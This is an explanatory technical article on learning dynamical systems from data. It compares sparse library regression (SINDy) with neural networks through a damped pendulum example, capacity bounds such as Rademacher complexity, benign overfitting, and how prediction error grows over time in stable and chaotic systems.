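# Why sparse library models can extrapolate better than neural networks when learning dynamical systems

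## Learning a differential equation from data

A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change over time under a fixed rule. Examples are the angle and speed of a pendulum, the populations of a predator and its prey, and the temperature and concentrations inside a chemical reactor. When researchers cannot derive the rule from physical law, they try to infer it from measurements. One way is to start with a fixed list of ordinary mathematical functions and build the rule from the few needed to fit the data. *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced the best-known method of this kind, SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics). Another way is to train a neural network, a flexible function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, until it reproduces the measurements.

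Both approaches can fit a data set closely, but they often differ in how well they extrapolate, that is, predict outside the data. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (Li, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2026) states the common view among practitioners that a SINDy model tends to extrapolate better than a model with far more parameters than it needs, such as a neural network. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators with Shallow Recurrent Decoder* (Gao, Williams and Kutz, 2025) offers a theoretical reason, which is that the library model has fewer functions to choose from. Assessing that reason requires some vocabulary and a fairly exact understanding of what each method does with the data.

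### The damped pendulum

Take a rigid pendulum with some friction at the pivot. Two numbers fix everything about its future: the angle θ from the vertical, in radians, and the angular velocity ω. Together they make up the *state*, and the set of all possible states is the *state space*, here a plane with θ along one axis and ω along the other. If time runs in units that make gravity divided by arm length equal to 1, and friction has strength 0.2, the pendulum obeys

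dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = −sin θ − 0.2 ω

The right-hand sides form the *vector field*, the function f in dx/dt = f(x). It assigns each state an arrow that gives the direction and rate of change. At θ = 1, ω = 1 the arrow is (1, −1.04), so the angle is growing and the speed is dropping. A *trajectory* is the path that a state traces by following the arrows. Computers usually trace it in small steps. Euler's method, the simplest, multiplies the arrow by a short time step, adds the result to the state, and repeats from the new state.

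Friction makes almost every trajectory spiral in towards a state of rest. Such a resting state is an *attractor*, a set of states that trajectories approach and then never leave. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states that end up there. The pendulum has one basin if θ resets after each full turn, and many if θ counts the turns. When θ counts turns, the hanging positions at 0, 2π and 4π are separate attractors, and a hard enough kick carries the pendulum from one basin into the next. A system with several basins is *multistable*. The upright position also has a zero arrow, but it is not an attractor because the slightest push sends the pendulum away from it. The trajectories that end exactly there form the borders between basins. Other attractors are closed loops, and some are chaotic, which means that neighbouring trajectories on them separate exponentially fast.

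The learning problem is to estimate f from states measured at n times, in order to compute trajectories that nobody has measured.

### How SINDy works

SINDy assumes that f is a sum of only a few simple terms. The pendulum satisfies this assumption, since its equation for ω has two terms. The user writes down a *library* of p candidate functions that probably contains the terms of f, and a regression identifies which q of them are active. The version that Brunton and colleagues published works as follows.

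1. Measure the state at n instants and estimate its time derivative at each, usually from differences between neighbouring measurements.
2. Evaluate every library function at every measured state. This gives a table with n rows and p columns.
3. Find by least squares the p coefficients for which the weighted sum of the columns comes closest to the estimated derivatives. Each state variable gets its own regression.
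4. Set to zero every coefficient whose size falls below a threshold λ.
5. Repeat the least-squares fit with the surviving columns only, apply the threshold again, and go on until the set of survivors stops changing.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Let the library be 1, θ, ω, θ² and sin θ, and suppose an experimenter estimates dω/dt at eight states. At θ = 1, ω = 1 the speed sensor reads 1.108 a tenth of a time unit before and 0.892 a tenth after, so the estimate is (0.892 − 1.108)/0.2 = −1.08. The true value is −1.04. Reading errors of well under a hundredth have turned into an error of four hundredths, because the calculation divides them by a short time interval. The other seven estimates carry errors of similar or smaller size:

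| θ | ω | estimated dω/dt | true dω/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.08 | −1.04 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.68 | −0.64 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| −1 | −1 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.07 | −1.11 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.73 | −0.71 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| −2 | −1 | 1.13 | 1.11 |

Each state supplies one row of the library table. The state θ = 2, ω = −1, for instance, gives 1, 2, −1, 4 and 0.909. Least squares on all five columns, then a threshold of 0.1 and a second fit, produce these coefficients:

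| | 1 | θ | ω | θ² | sin θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first fit | −0.016 | 0.035 | −0.196 | 0.006 | −1.076 |
| after deletion and refit | 0 | 0 | −0.196 | 0 | −1.015 |
| truth | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −1 |

The first fit gives all five functions nonzero coefficients, as ordinary regression nearly always does, but three of them only fit noise. Removing those three also corrects the sine coefficient, because the fit can no longer offset a change in the sin θ term with an opposing change in the θ term.

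The model depends heavily on the threshold λ. At λ = 0.3, the friction term would also be removed, and the model pendulum would swing forever. At λ = 0.03, the spurious 0.035 θ would stay. It does no harm within the range of the data, because the sine coefficient compensates for it. But if the pendulum goes over the top three times, to θ = 6π, gravity exerts no turning force, while the leftover term contributes about two thirds of gravity's maximum. To choose λ, Brunton and colleagues advise holding back some data for testing and plotting accuracy against the number of terms to find the elbow, beyond which more terms add little accuracy.

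They tested a slightly larger problem, a damped linear oscillator, using a library of 21 polynomial terms in x and y. The procedure recovered dx/dt = −0.1015x + 2.0027y and dy/dt = −1.9990x − 0.0994y. The true coefficients are −0.1, 2, −2 and −0.1, and the procedure set the other 19 coefficients in each equation to exactly zero.

Results like this depend on three practical conditions. First, the library has to contain the right functions, or something near them, and no one can guarantee that in advance. Fasel, Kutz and colleagues, in *Ensemble-SINDy* (2022), recommend starting with low-order polynomials and enlarging the library until a sparse and accurate model is found. Second, the coordinates have to suit the library. Li and colleagues give the example of a camera that records the horizontal and vertical position of the pendulum's bob. The equation is no longer short in those coordinates,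 whereas in terms of the angle it has a single sine term (without friction). Third, the derivatives have to be accurate enough. Li and colleagues point out that a ripple of amplitude A and frequency w in the measurements becomes a ripple of amplitude A times w in the derivative, so fast noise causes the largest errors. Smoothing helps, and so do variants of the method that avoid pointwise derivatives.

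The data must also cover enough of the system's behaviour. If the trajectories are too short or all start in the same small region, the regression can produce a wrong equation even when the library contains the right terms.

### How neural networks learn the same system

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average error on the data. The user does not have to supply a list of terms. Designs differ mainly in what they take as input and what the training compares with the measurements.

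The simplest design is a one-step network, which takes the pendulum's current state and returns the state one time step later. Training needs only pairs of successive states. *Constructing Neural Network-Based Models for Simulating Dynamical Systems* (Legaard, Schranz and colleagues, 2021) trains one with eight hidden layers of 32 units on 100 such pairs from a frictionless pendulum, with starting angles and speeds between −1 and 1. To predict further ahead, the user repeatedly feeds the output back in as the next input, which produces a *rollout*. A similar design returns the change in the state, which the user adds to the current state, much like an Euler step. A recurrent network adds a memory, a list of internal numbers that it updates at every step, so that a prediction can depend on the recent past as well as the present. This is useful when a sensor records the angle but not the speed.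 In their own pendulum demonstration, Gao and colleagues use a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network in which trained switches control how much of the memory each new input overwrites. Theirs has three layers of 500 units, which in the usual GRU layout comes to nearly four million weights, compared with five coefficients in the worked example above.

A neural ODE keeps the differential equation but replaces f with a neural network. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues introduced the idea in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018). For the pendulum, the network takes (θ, ω) and returns their rates of change, a standard numerical solver uses these to compute a trajectory from a measured starting state, and training compares that trajectory with the measured one. The user therefore never has to estimate a derivative from noisy data, but every weight adjustment requires working out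 how the end of a trajectory depends on the weights. *Lecture notes on rough paths and applications to machine learning* (2024) describes two ways to do this. One differentiates through each arithmetic operation of the solver. The other, which Chen and colleagues use, treats the solver as a black box and gets the same gradient by solving a second differential equation, the adjoint equation, backwards in time. A neural ODE and a SINDy model are both learned vector fields, and they differ in the functions available to build the field.

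A reservoir computer leaves most of its network untrained. Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, describe the standard construction. A few dozen to a few thousand units, with random connections that never change, receive the measured state u as input, and their activations r move forward by

r(next) = (1 − a) r + a tanh(W r + V u + b)

where W, V and b are random and a sets how quickly old inputs fade. During training the real measurements drive this "reservoir", and a single linear regression, with a penalty on large coefficients, finds the output weights that turn r into a prediction of the next measurement. For forecasting, the output takes over as the input and the reservoir runs by itself. A short stretch of real data has to come first, to bring the activations into step with the system. In one respect this is closer to SINDy than to the other networks, since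 both come down to linear regression on functions that were there before the data. But the reservoir's functions are random ones of the whole recent history, and the regression keeps all of them.

### Three kinds of extrapolation

"Outside the data" can mean at least three things, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

**Longer times.** Suppose the training data follow the pendulum for 20 time units and the user wants to predict the next 200. Because the pendulum is winding down, it will mostly visit states close to ones in the data. The learned vector field may be accurate everywhere the prediction goes, but each small error shifts the starting point of the next step. On a chaotic attractor, no model can track an individual trajectory for long, so researchers check whether the model reproduces the attractor's shape and long-run statistics. According to *Out-of-Domain Generalization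 in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024), the best current methods can do this for systems with a single attractor.

**New states.** Suppose the data contain only small swings and the user wants to predict what happens after a release from near the top. At θ = 0.1, sin θ differs from θ by less than 0.2 per cent, so a sine and a straight line fit small swings almost equally well. At θ = 3, the sine is 0.14 and the straight line gives 3. Norton and colleagues note that the arrows in one part of state space do not in general determine the arrows elsewhere. A method can fill the gap only through its *inductive bias*, meaning whatever leads it to select one function over others that fit the data equally well. Much of SINDy's bias is visible in its library, whereas a network's bias comes from its architecture and training procedure and is much harder to identify.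 Göring and colleagues concentrate on the hardest version of the problem, where the training data come from some basins and the test data come from another basin with a different attractor.

A pendulum with a longer arm or a stiffer pivot has different parameter values, which change the equation itself. Data from one pendulum don't directly show how the motion depends on arm length, so the training set normally has to cover several settings. Brunton and colleagues treat the parameter as an additional state variable with derivative zero, which lets it appear in library terms. They used this method on the logistic map, a one-line equation that produces chaos at some values of its single parameter, and recovered the equation, including the parameter, from data at ten values between 2.5 and 3.95. A network can also take the parameter as an additional input. For either method, extrapolation then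 means predicting the motion at a parameter value outside the range in the data.

### The argument from expressive power

Gao and colleagues make their case in a paper about SINDy-SHRED, a hybrid method that uses a recurrent network to reconstruct a whole field, such as sea surface temperature, from a few sensors. Training also pushes the network's internal state toward following a sparse library equation. Their general argument does not depend on that design. They compare two *function classes*, the sets of all functions that each method could return. The library class contains every weighted sum of the p library functions, and the network class contains every function that a given architecture can compute as its weights vary.

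Two further terms come from statistics. The *training loss* is a model's average error on the n samples, and the *true loss* is its expected error on new data from the same distribution. The true loss minus the training loss is the *generalisation gap*. In premises, the argument is:

- **P1.** The greater the expressive power of a function class, the larger its generalisation gap.
- **P2.** Neural networks have very great expressive power.
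- **P3.** A larger generalisation gap means worse extrapolation.
- **Conclusion.** A library class of moderate size extrapolates better than a neural network.

For P1, Gao and colleagues appeal to empirical process theory, the branch of statistics that studies how far sample averages can stray from their expected values across a whole class of functions. Their intuition is that a slight disturbance of the data moves the fitted function only slightly when the class is small, but can change performance a lot when the class is too expressive. P2 rests on the fact that networks are universal approximators, meaning that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. They leave P3 unstated, but their step from larger generalisation error to poor extrapolation, marked only by the word "therefore", depends on it.

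They call the SINDy library class "moderately sized" rather than weak, and polynomials and sines can together approximate a very wide range of functions. They also attribute SINDy's advantage to modeling continuous time, whereas many networks learn to predict the state a fixed time step ahead. Two theorems are meant to make the comparison exact. One bounds the prediction error of a library model fitted by least squares, and the other bounds the error of a network in a rollout.

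## Expressive power and the gap between training loss and true loss

According to P1, a more expressive function class has a larger generalisation gap. Statistical learning theory has a precise theorem of this kind, but it concerns the largest gap of any function in the class. Training returns a single function, whose gap may be much smaller. The main dispute about neural networks is how much smaller this gap is, and judging P1 requires taking a view on it.

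### Why the best fit looks better than it is

Suppose the sample consists of n pairs (x, y), where x is a measured state and y is the estimated rate of change there. A loss function scores each prediction, for example by the square of f(x) − y. In symbols, the two losses that Gao and colleagues compare are:

training loss of f = (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

true loss of f = E[loss(f(x), y)]

Here E is the expected value over new pairs. The theory assumes that the pairs are independent, but successive states on one trajectory are correlated, so a thousand closely spaced pendulum readings may count as far fewer than a thousand independent pairs in the formulas below.

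For a function chosen before seeing the data, the training loss is a fair estimate of the true loss, because the errors of individual measurements tend to cancel. This is no longer the case for a function fitted by least squares, because the fit adapts to the errors in one particular sample. The table shows the size of this effect for the eight pendulum measurements from the worked example. The middle column gives the expected squared error on fresh estimates at the same eight states, with independent errors of the same average size. All losses are in millionths.

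| model | training loss | expected loss on fresh estimates | gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| true equation | 768 | 768 | 0 |
| two terms, after deletion and refit | 591 | 945 | 354 |
| all five terms | 267 | 1,269 | 1,002 |

The five-term model fits the sample almost three times as closely as the true equation does. On new estimates, its loss is nearly five times its training loss, and it ranks last among the models.

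Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, trace the difficulty to the fitted function's gap between training loss and true loss. The fitted function's true loss exceeds that of the best function in the class by the sum of three terms: the fitted function's gap, the difference between the two functions' training losses, and the best function's gap with the sign reversed. The second term cannot be positive, because the fitted function has the lowest training loss in the class. The third shrinks like 1/√n, because the best function does not depend on the sample. Only the first is hard to control, and the usual method is *uniform convergence*, which means bounding the gaps of all functions in the class at once. If the largest gap is small, the fitted function's gap is small too, whichever function is fitted.

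### Fitting random signs

The largest gap depends on how well the class can fit pure noise, and *Rademacher complexity* measures this directly. Toss a coin for each of the n inputs to get a sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, and find the function in the class F whose values correlate most strongly with those signs. The complexity is the average of that correlation over samples and coin tosses:

Rₙ(F) = E max |(1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)|, with the maximum over all f in F

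If every function takes values between −1 and 1, the complexity lies between 0 and 1. It is at most 1/√n for a class with a single function, and it equals 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the standard theorem, in the form that Bartlett and colleagues give, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class satisfies

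true loss ≤ training loss + 2 Rₙ(loss class) + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, and is 0.043 when n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The middle term accounts for capacity through the complexity of the "loss class", the set of losses that the functions in F produce. This complexity is at most 2c times that of F if the loss changes by no more than c times the change in the prediction and is zero when the prediction is zero. Shifting the loss to meet the second condition adds a term of order 1/√n. For squared error, a finite c exists only if predictions and targets stay within a bounded range.

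A short proof in Yang's 2022 thesis, *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks*, explains the factor of 2. The proof replaces the unknown expected value with the average of a second, independent sample of the same size, so the gap becomes a difference between two sample averages. Swapping the i-th points of the two samples flips the sign of one term in that difference and leaves all probabilities unchanged, so the proof can multiply the terms by random signs. Each sample then contributes one copy of Rₙ.

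Bartlett and colleagues also show that the expected largest gap is at least half the complexity of the loss class, minus about 0.6/√n. P1 is therefore a theorem if "gap" means the largest gap in the class.

### The complexity of a library and of a network

For a library model the calculation takes a few lines. Write φ(x) for the list of p library values at state x and c for the coefficients, so that f(x) is the product c·φ(x). Suppose c has length at most W and φ(x) has length at most M, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The correlation with the random signs is then

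(1/n) Σ σᵢ c·φ(xᵢ) = c·v, where v = (1/n) Σ σᵢ φ(xᵢ)

The best c points in the direction of v and has length W, which makes the correlation W times the length of v. Products of two different random signs average to zero, so the average squared length of v is just the sum of the squared lengths of the φ(xᵢ), divided by n². That is at most M²/n. An average length never exceeds the square root of the average squared length, and therefore

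Rₙ(library class) ≤ WM/√n

With WM = 10 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 0.32, and halving it takes four times the data. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, point out that the number of coefficients does not appear in this classical result. It can still affect the bound through M, since p functions with values between −1 and 1 can give a φ(x) of length √p. In the pendulum example, M = 4.8 is large enough for all eight states and W = 1.1 is large enough for both fits, so the bound is 0.17 for a thousand measurements. For the eight measurements actually used, it is 1.9, which is larger than any rate of change in the table, so it gives no useful guarantee.

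All this depends on W, the upper limit on the size of the coefficients. Without a limit, making the coefficient vector a million times longer makes the correlation a million times larger, so the Rademacher complexity is infinite. Plain SINDy sets no such limit, because its threshold λ removes only small coefficients. Measures of capacity that ignore scale stay finite, because p coefficients can produce every pattern of signs on at most p points. But Rademacher complexity can support the claim that the SINDy class is "moderately sized" only if we assume a limit on the coefficients.

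The corresponding assumption for a network limits the weights. Take a network with k layers of weights and the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Let B be the largest allowed Frobenius norm of a layer, that is, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For inputs of length at most 1, Golowich and colleagues proved that

Rₙ(network class) ≤ (√(2 ln 2 · k) + 1) Bᵏ / √n

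This bound is of order √k Bᵏ/√n. The factor Bᵏ appears because each layer can stretch its input by a factor of up to B, and these factors multiply. Earlier proofs removed one layer at a time and picked up a factor of 2 for each ReLU, or 2ᵏ in total. Golowich and colleagues removed the layers inside an exponential and took the logarithm at the end, which replaces the 2ᵏ with about √k. Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, showed that the √k can often be removed too. The product of the norms remains, and Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that it generally cannot be removed.

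With three layers, B = 2 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.77. The one-step pendulum network that Legaard and colleagues trained has nine layers. At that depth, with the same B and n, the bound is 73, and reducing it to 0.32 would take more than 50 million samples. B = 2 is a modest limit, which a layer of 32 by 32 weights reaches when the typical weight is 1/16.

Both bounds are a scale divided by √n, and the scale depends on the limits the user assumes, so the library's apparent advantage can reverse. With B = 1, the nine-layer bound is only 0.14, less than half the bound for a library with WM = 10. High powers of a state variable can also make M very large. The bounds can therefore be used to compare particular classes under particular limits, but they don't rank libraries above networks in general. Gao and colleagues apply a network bound of this form over many prediction steps, which raises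 further problems discussed later.

### Capacity is not the number of parameters

A network with four million weights is usually more expressive than a library with five coefficients, but parameter count can be a very misleading measure of expressive power. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the standard counterexample, the class of functions sin(wx), which has one parameter, w. On suitably chosen points, w can be set so that the sign of sin(wx) matches any pattern.

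At the points x = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, setting w = 101π makes wx equal to 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive. Setting w = 111π makes the sines negative, negative and positive. In general, w is π plus 10π if the first sign should be negative, 100π if the second should be negative, and so on. This works for any number of points in this sequence, so the complexity of this one-parameter class of signs is 1 on such samples, however large n is.

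The pendulum library also contains a sine, but its frequency is fixed and only its coefficient is free, so it adds one column to the regression. Fitting the frequency too would add only one more parameter but give the class far greater capacity.

The theorem does not depend on the simplicity of individual functions either. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a class can have low capacity even if each of its members is very complicated. For example, ten enormous networks with weights fixed in advance would form a small class. SINDy's final equation is short and readable, but the capacity argument depends on how many different functions the procedure could have returned, not on the length of that equation.

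### The cost of a small class

A model can have a small gap and still predict very badly. Suppose the pendulum library contains only 1, θ and ω. The best fit at the eight states is then dω/dt = −0.53θ − 0.2ω, and even with perfect derivatives its average squared error is 0.060, nearly eighty times the average squared measurement error. More measurements at those states won't reduce this error. It is *approximation error*, the loss that remains even with the best function in the class. The rest of the true loss is *estimation error*, the extra loss from having to find that function with limited data. Enlarging the class tends to lower approximation error and raise estimation error.

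One classical remedy is to order the classes by complexity and choose among them by adding a penalty to the training loss. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if each class's penalty is at least as large as the largest gap between training loss and true loss in that class, the method does about as well as if the class with the best compromise had been chosen in advance. SINDy's threshold and the search for an elbow in the accuracy curve are informal versions of the same trade-off. These methods reduce only estimation error, so changing λ can't make up for a sine that is missing from the library.

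So Gao and colleagues' comparison holds only if the library has low approximation error as well as a smaller gap between training loss and true loss. No capacity bound can establish that the approximation error is low.

### Networks that fit random labels

In 2016 a simple experiment did serious damage to the idea that capacity explains how well networks predict. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained again, with the same settings. One network, a small version of the Inception architecture with 1.6 million weights, gave these results without any explicit measure against overfitting:

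| labels | training accuracy | test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| real | 100% | 85.75% |
| random | 100% | 9.78% |

With random labels, the test accuracy is the same as guessing. The gap between training and test accuracy is 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels, although the function class and the training procedure are the same. A bound that depends only on the class has to cover both cases, so it cannot be below 90 points. A network that fits random labels perfectly has a Rademacher complexity of about 1, and the theorem then guarantees only that the true loss is below some number greater than 1. Statisticians call such a bound *vacuous*.

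Penalising large weights and training on randomly cropped copies of the images raised test accuracy to 89 per cent. This was a useful improvement, but the network reached most of that accuracy without either measure. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap between training loss and true loss.

This does not contradict the theorem. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, low capacity is necessary for a guarantee that holds for every data distribution, but a method can succeed on a particular distribution without such a guarantee. This seriously weakens P1, because the gap may still be small even though high expressive power removes the guarantee that it will be. The experiment strengthens P2 by showing that the networks are expressive enough to memorise noise, but the two premises together still don't imply a large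 gap.

It is easy to see that the bounds fail when the data are noisy. Suppose a network passes exactly through derivative estimates that contain random errors. Its training loss is zero, but its true loss is at least as large as the noise. The gap is therefore at least the noise level, however large n is, and so is any valid bound on the gap. Yet the predictions may be nearly as good as the noise permits. Researchers call this *benign overfitting*, or benign interpolation. In the cases that Bartlett and colleagues could analyse, the fitted function is the sum of a simple part, which predicts well, and a spiky part, which fits the noise at the training points and is close to zero almost everywhere else.

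A related finding is *double descent*. As a class grows, the error on new data first falls and then rises, as classical statistics predicts. At around the size where the class can just fit the training data perfectly, the error starts to fall again, sometimes to below its earlier minimum. The usual explanation is that a larger class contains more functions that fit the data exactly, so the smoothest of them is at least as smooth as the smoothest in a smaller class. Sterkenburg and colleagues trace this explanation to Belkin and colleagues, who described the curve in 2019.

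It is uncertain how far this carries over to dynamical systems. The best-known examples use images with thousands of pixels, whereas a pendulum has two state variables. Bartlett and colleagues review a family of regression methods for which overfitting can be benign as the number of input variables grows, and an example with a fixed number of inputs where it cannot be. The spiky part is harmless only when there are enough input dimensions, and two may be too few.

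### Does the selected solution matter more than the class?

A defender of networks could reply that training never reaches most of the class. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, tends to end at particular kinds of solution. For linear models with more coefficients than data, Zhang and colleagues show that it finds the exact fit with the smallest coefficients. If something similar holds for deep networks, the right measure would be the complexity of the solutions that training selects.

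The obvious way to develop the reply is to apply the usual bounds to a smaller class, such as networks with weights as small as those that training finds, but these bounds can get worse with more data, and then they don't explain why more data helps. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two such bounds on five-layer networks that classify handwritten digits. As the training set size n grew, the test error fell roughly as n to the power −0.43, while the bounds rose at least as fast as n to the power 0.68 because the weights grew with the amount of data. These networks were trained with weight updates after every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

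They also proved that choosing a smaller class more carefully does not always give a useful bound. In their linear example, each input has a few informative coordinates and a very large number of random ones. One round of gradient descent gives a classifier with the correct weights on the informative coordinates, but its weights on the random coordinates are a sum of the random parts of the training inputs. These extra weights have almost no effect on new inputs, so the classifier is nearly always right. But if we flip the signs of the random coordinates in every training input, the same classifier gets all of the altered examples wrong. The altered data set is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform bound has to hold for nearly all data sets and all selected classifiers together, so it cannot exclude every pairing of a classifier with a data set it gets wrong. The bound is therefore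 vacuous even when the class contains only classifiers that training selects and that predict almost perfectly.

A trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units behaved the same way on a task with two concentric spheres. Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether uniform convergence might work for training with an explicit penalty on the weights. For training without one, their examples mean that a defence of networks may have to rely on some property of the selected function itself instead of uniform convergence.

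Smoothness is the most promising candidate for dynamical systems. De Oliveira, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on Lipschitz-Minimal Interpolation*, study what happens if training deliberately picks the function with the smallest Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Let g be the true function with constant L, let f be the fitted one with constant L_f, and let d be the distance from a state x to the nearest training point. Moving from x to that point changes g by at most Ld and f by at most L_f d. At the training point itself, the two differ by no more than the measurement error plus the misfit that the user allows. So

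|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ (L + L_f) d + measurement error + allowed misfit

If the allowed misfit is at least as large as the largest measurement error, g is one of the candidates, so the smoothest candidate has a constant of at most L. The first term is then at most 2Ld, no matter how many parameters the class has. Nearly the same bound holds for networks, because they can come as close as desired to the smoothest fit.

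This is a guarantee for an overparameterised network, and de Oliveira and colleagues use it to learn a stable vector field with certified bounds on the simulation error. The method needs special layers and a special training procedure, because ordinary training does not minimise the Lipschitz constant, which can be very large in deep networks. It also needs data throughout the state space. For n random points without noise, the error shrinks like (ln n / n) to the power 1/m, where m is the number of state variables. With a thousand points, the error is 0.08 for a pendulum and 0.61 for a system with ten variables, up to a constant factor.

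Sterkenburg and colleagues, writing in August 2026, argue that explanations of this sort depend on an assumption about the world. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to good prediction, as the classical theorem does for low capacity. Some recent bounds give meaningful numbers for large networks by giving better guarantees to those that can be compressed to a short description, but these bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible. The smoothness guarantee likewise assumes that the true function has a moderate Lipschitz constant, which is often reasonable for a vector field from physics.

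SINDy's preference for few terms is also an assumption. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that whether a function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, and in SINDy that language is the library. The pendulum's gravity term is a single entry if the library contains sin θ, but an infinite series if it contains only powers of θ. With either library, limited capacity keeps the gap between training loss and true loss small, provided the coefficients stay bounded. But a short equation is close to the true one only if the true equation is also short when written in the functions the user chose.

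## How a small error in the equation grows over time

The capacity bounds apply to the error in the rate of change at a single state. In a forecast, these errors build up from step to step, at a rate that depends on how strongly the system amplifies them. The standard calculation of this growth applies to any learned vector field, whether it comes from a library or a network.

### From a wrong arrow to a wrong trajectory

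Let f be the true vector field and h the learned one. The Lipschitz constant of f, its largest stretching factor, is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y| for all states x and y

For a smooth vector field, L is the largest factor by which the *Jacobian*, the matrix of partial derivatives of f, stretches a vector at any state. For the damped pendulum, L is 1.1.

Now start the true system and the model from the same state. Let x be the true state at time t, z the predicted one, and d the distance between them. This distance cannot grow faster than the difference between the two arrows, f(x) − h(z). Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks*, bound the error by splitting this difference in two. One way to do it is

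f(x) − h(z) = [f(x) − f(z)] + [f(z) − h(z)]

The first bracket is there because the states have drifted apart. Even a perfect model would have this term, and its size is at most Ld. The second bracket is the error of the equation itself. Suppose it never exceeds a constant E (from here on the size of an error, not an expected value). Then

rate of change of d ≤ Ld + E

Grönwall's inequality turns this limit on the growth rate into a limit on d. Move Ld to the left and multiply both sides by e^(−Lt). The left side is then the rate of change of e^(−Lt) d, and the right side is E e^(−Lt). Integrating from 0 to T, with d = 0 at the start, and multiplying by e^(LT) gives

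d(T) ≤ (E/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

With E = 0.01 and L = 1, the bound is 0.017 at T = 1, 1.5 at T = 5 and 220 at T = 10. Some systems reach this bound exactly. For example, if the true equation is dx/dt = x and the model is dx/dt = x + 0.01, both starting from 0, the error at time T is 0.01(e^T − 1).

When LT is well below 1, the bound is close to ET, so the error grows roughly in proportion to time. Gao and colleagues suggest that library models often behave this way because L can be small locally. But the bound rises to 1.7 times ET at LT = 1 and 29 times ET at LT = 5.

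Long forecasts need very large amounts of data because the error bound grows exponentially with time. Suppose a forecast is useful until the bound reaches 1.5. Cutting E from 0.01 to 0.001 extends the useful forecast from T = 5 to T = 7.3, a gain of ln(10)/L = 2.3 time units. If E falls as 1/√n, as it does for a library that contains the true terms, this cut takes a hundred times as much data. Extending the forecast by another 2.3 units takes another hundredfold increase.

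E is also harder to keep small than training or test loss, because it is the largest error anywhere along the predicted path, while those losses are averages over data. Wei and colleagues derive the bound differently, measuring E along the true path and taking L from the learned field. This helps if the data cover the true path, but a trained network can have a much larger L than the system. They therefore build networks with a fixed upper limit on L. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system, the limit was 4.02. The root-mean-square error on test data was about 0.05, but they could only guarantee that the error stayed below 0.90. Putting 0.90 and 4.02 into the formula gives a bound of 12 on the prediction error after one time unit, although the oscillator's position only swings between about −2 and 2.

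### Systems in which errors shrink

Gao and colleagues remark that errors can grow exponentially even in linear problems. They do for dx/dt = x, but two solutions of dx/dt = −x approach each other like e^(−t). A model of the second equation with a constant error of 0.01 in the derivative is therefore never off by more than 0.01, although the Grönwall bound at T = 10 is 220. The bound is this large because it uses the Lipschitz constant, which doesn't depend on the sign and is 1 for both equations.

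A *one-sided Lipschitz constant* keeps the sign. It is the smallest number μ for which

(x − y)·(f(x) − f(y)) ≤ μ |x − y|² for all states x and y

Divided by |x − y|, the left side is the rate at which the distance between two true trajectories changes. The constant μ is never larger than L, and it is negative if all trajectories approach each other. The derivation above goes through with μ in place of L. For negative μ it gives

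d(T) ≤ (E/|μ|)(1 − e^(−|μ|T))

This bound stays below E/|μ| however long the forecast runs. For dx/dt = −x, μ is −1, so the bound stays below E.

For the pendulum, μ is 0.017 as long as both the true and the predicted angle stay within half a radian of hanging straight down. With E = 0.01, the error bound after 20 time units is then 0.24, compared with 36 million using the ordinary constant. Near the upright position μ is 0.9, so errors there can grow quickly, and a small one can change which side the pendulum falls on. The factor e^(LT) in a theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so a large value is weak evidence that a method forecasts badly.

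### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system the exponential growth is real. The usual test case is the Lorenz system, a three-variable caricature of convection in the atmosphere:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Trajectories of the Lorenz system circle one of two lobes and switch between them at irregular intervals. A tiny separation between two trajectories grows on average like e^(λt), where λ is the leading *Lyapunov exponent*. A system is chaotic if λ is positive. The Lorenz system's three exponents, one for each dimension of its state space, are about 0.906, 0 and −14.57. The last describes how fast neighbouring states fall onto the attractor.

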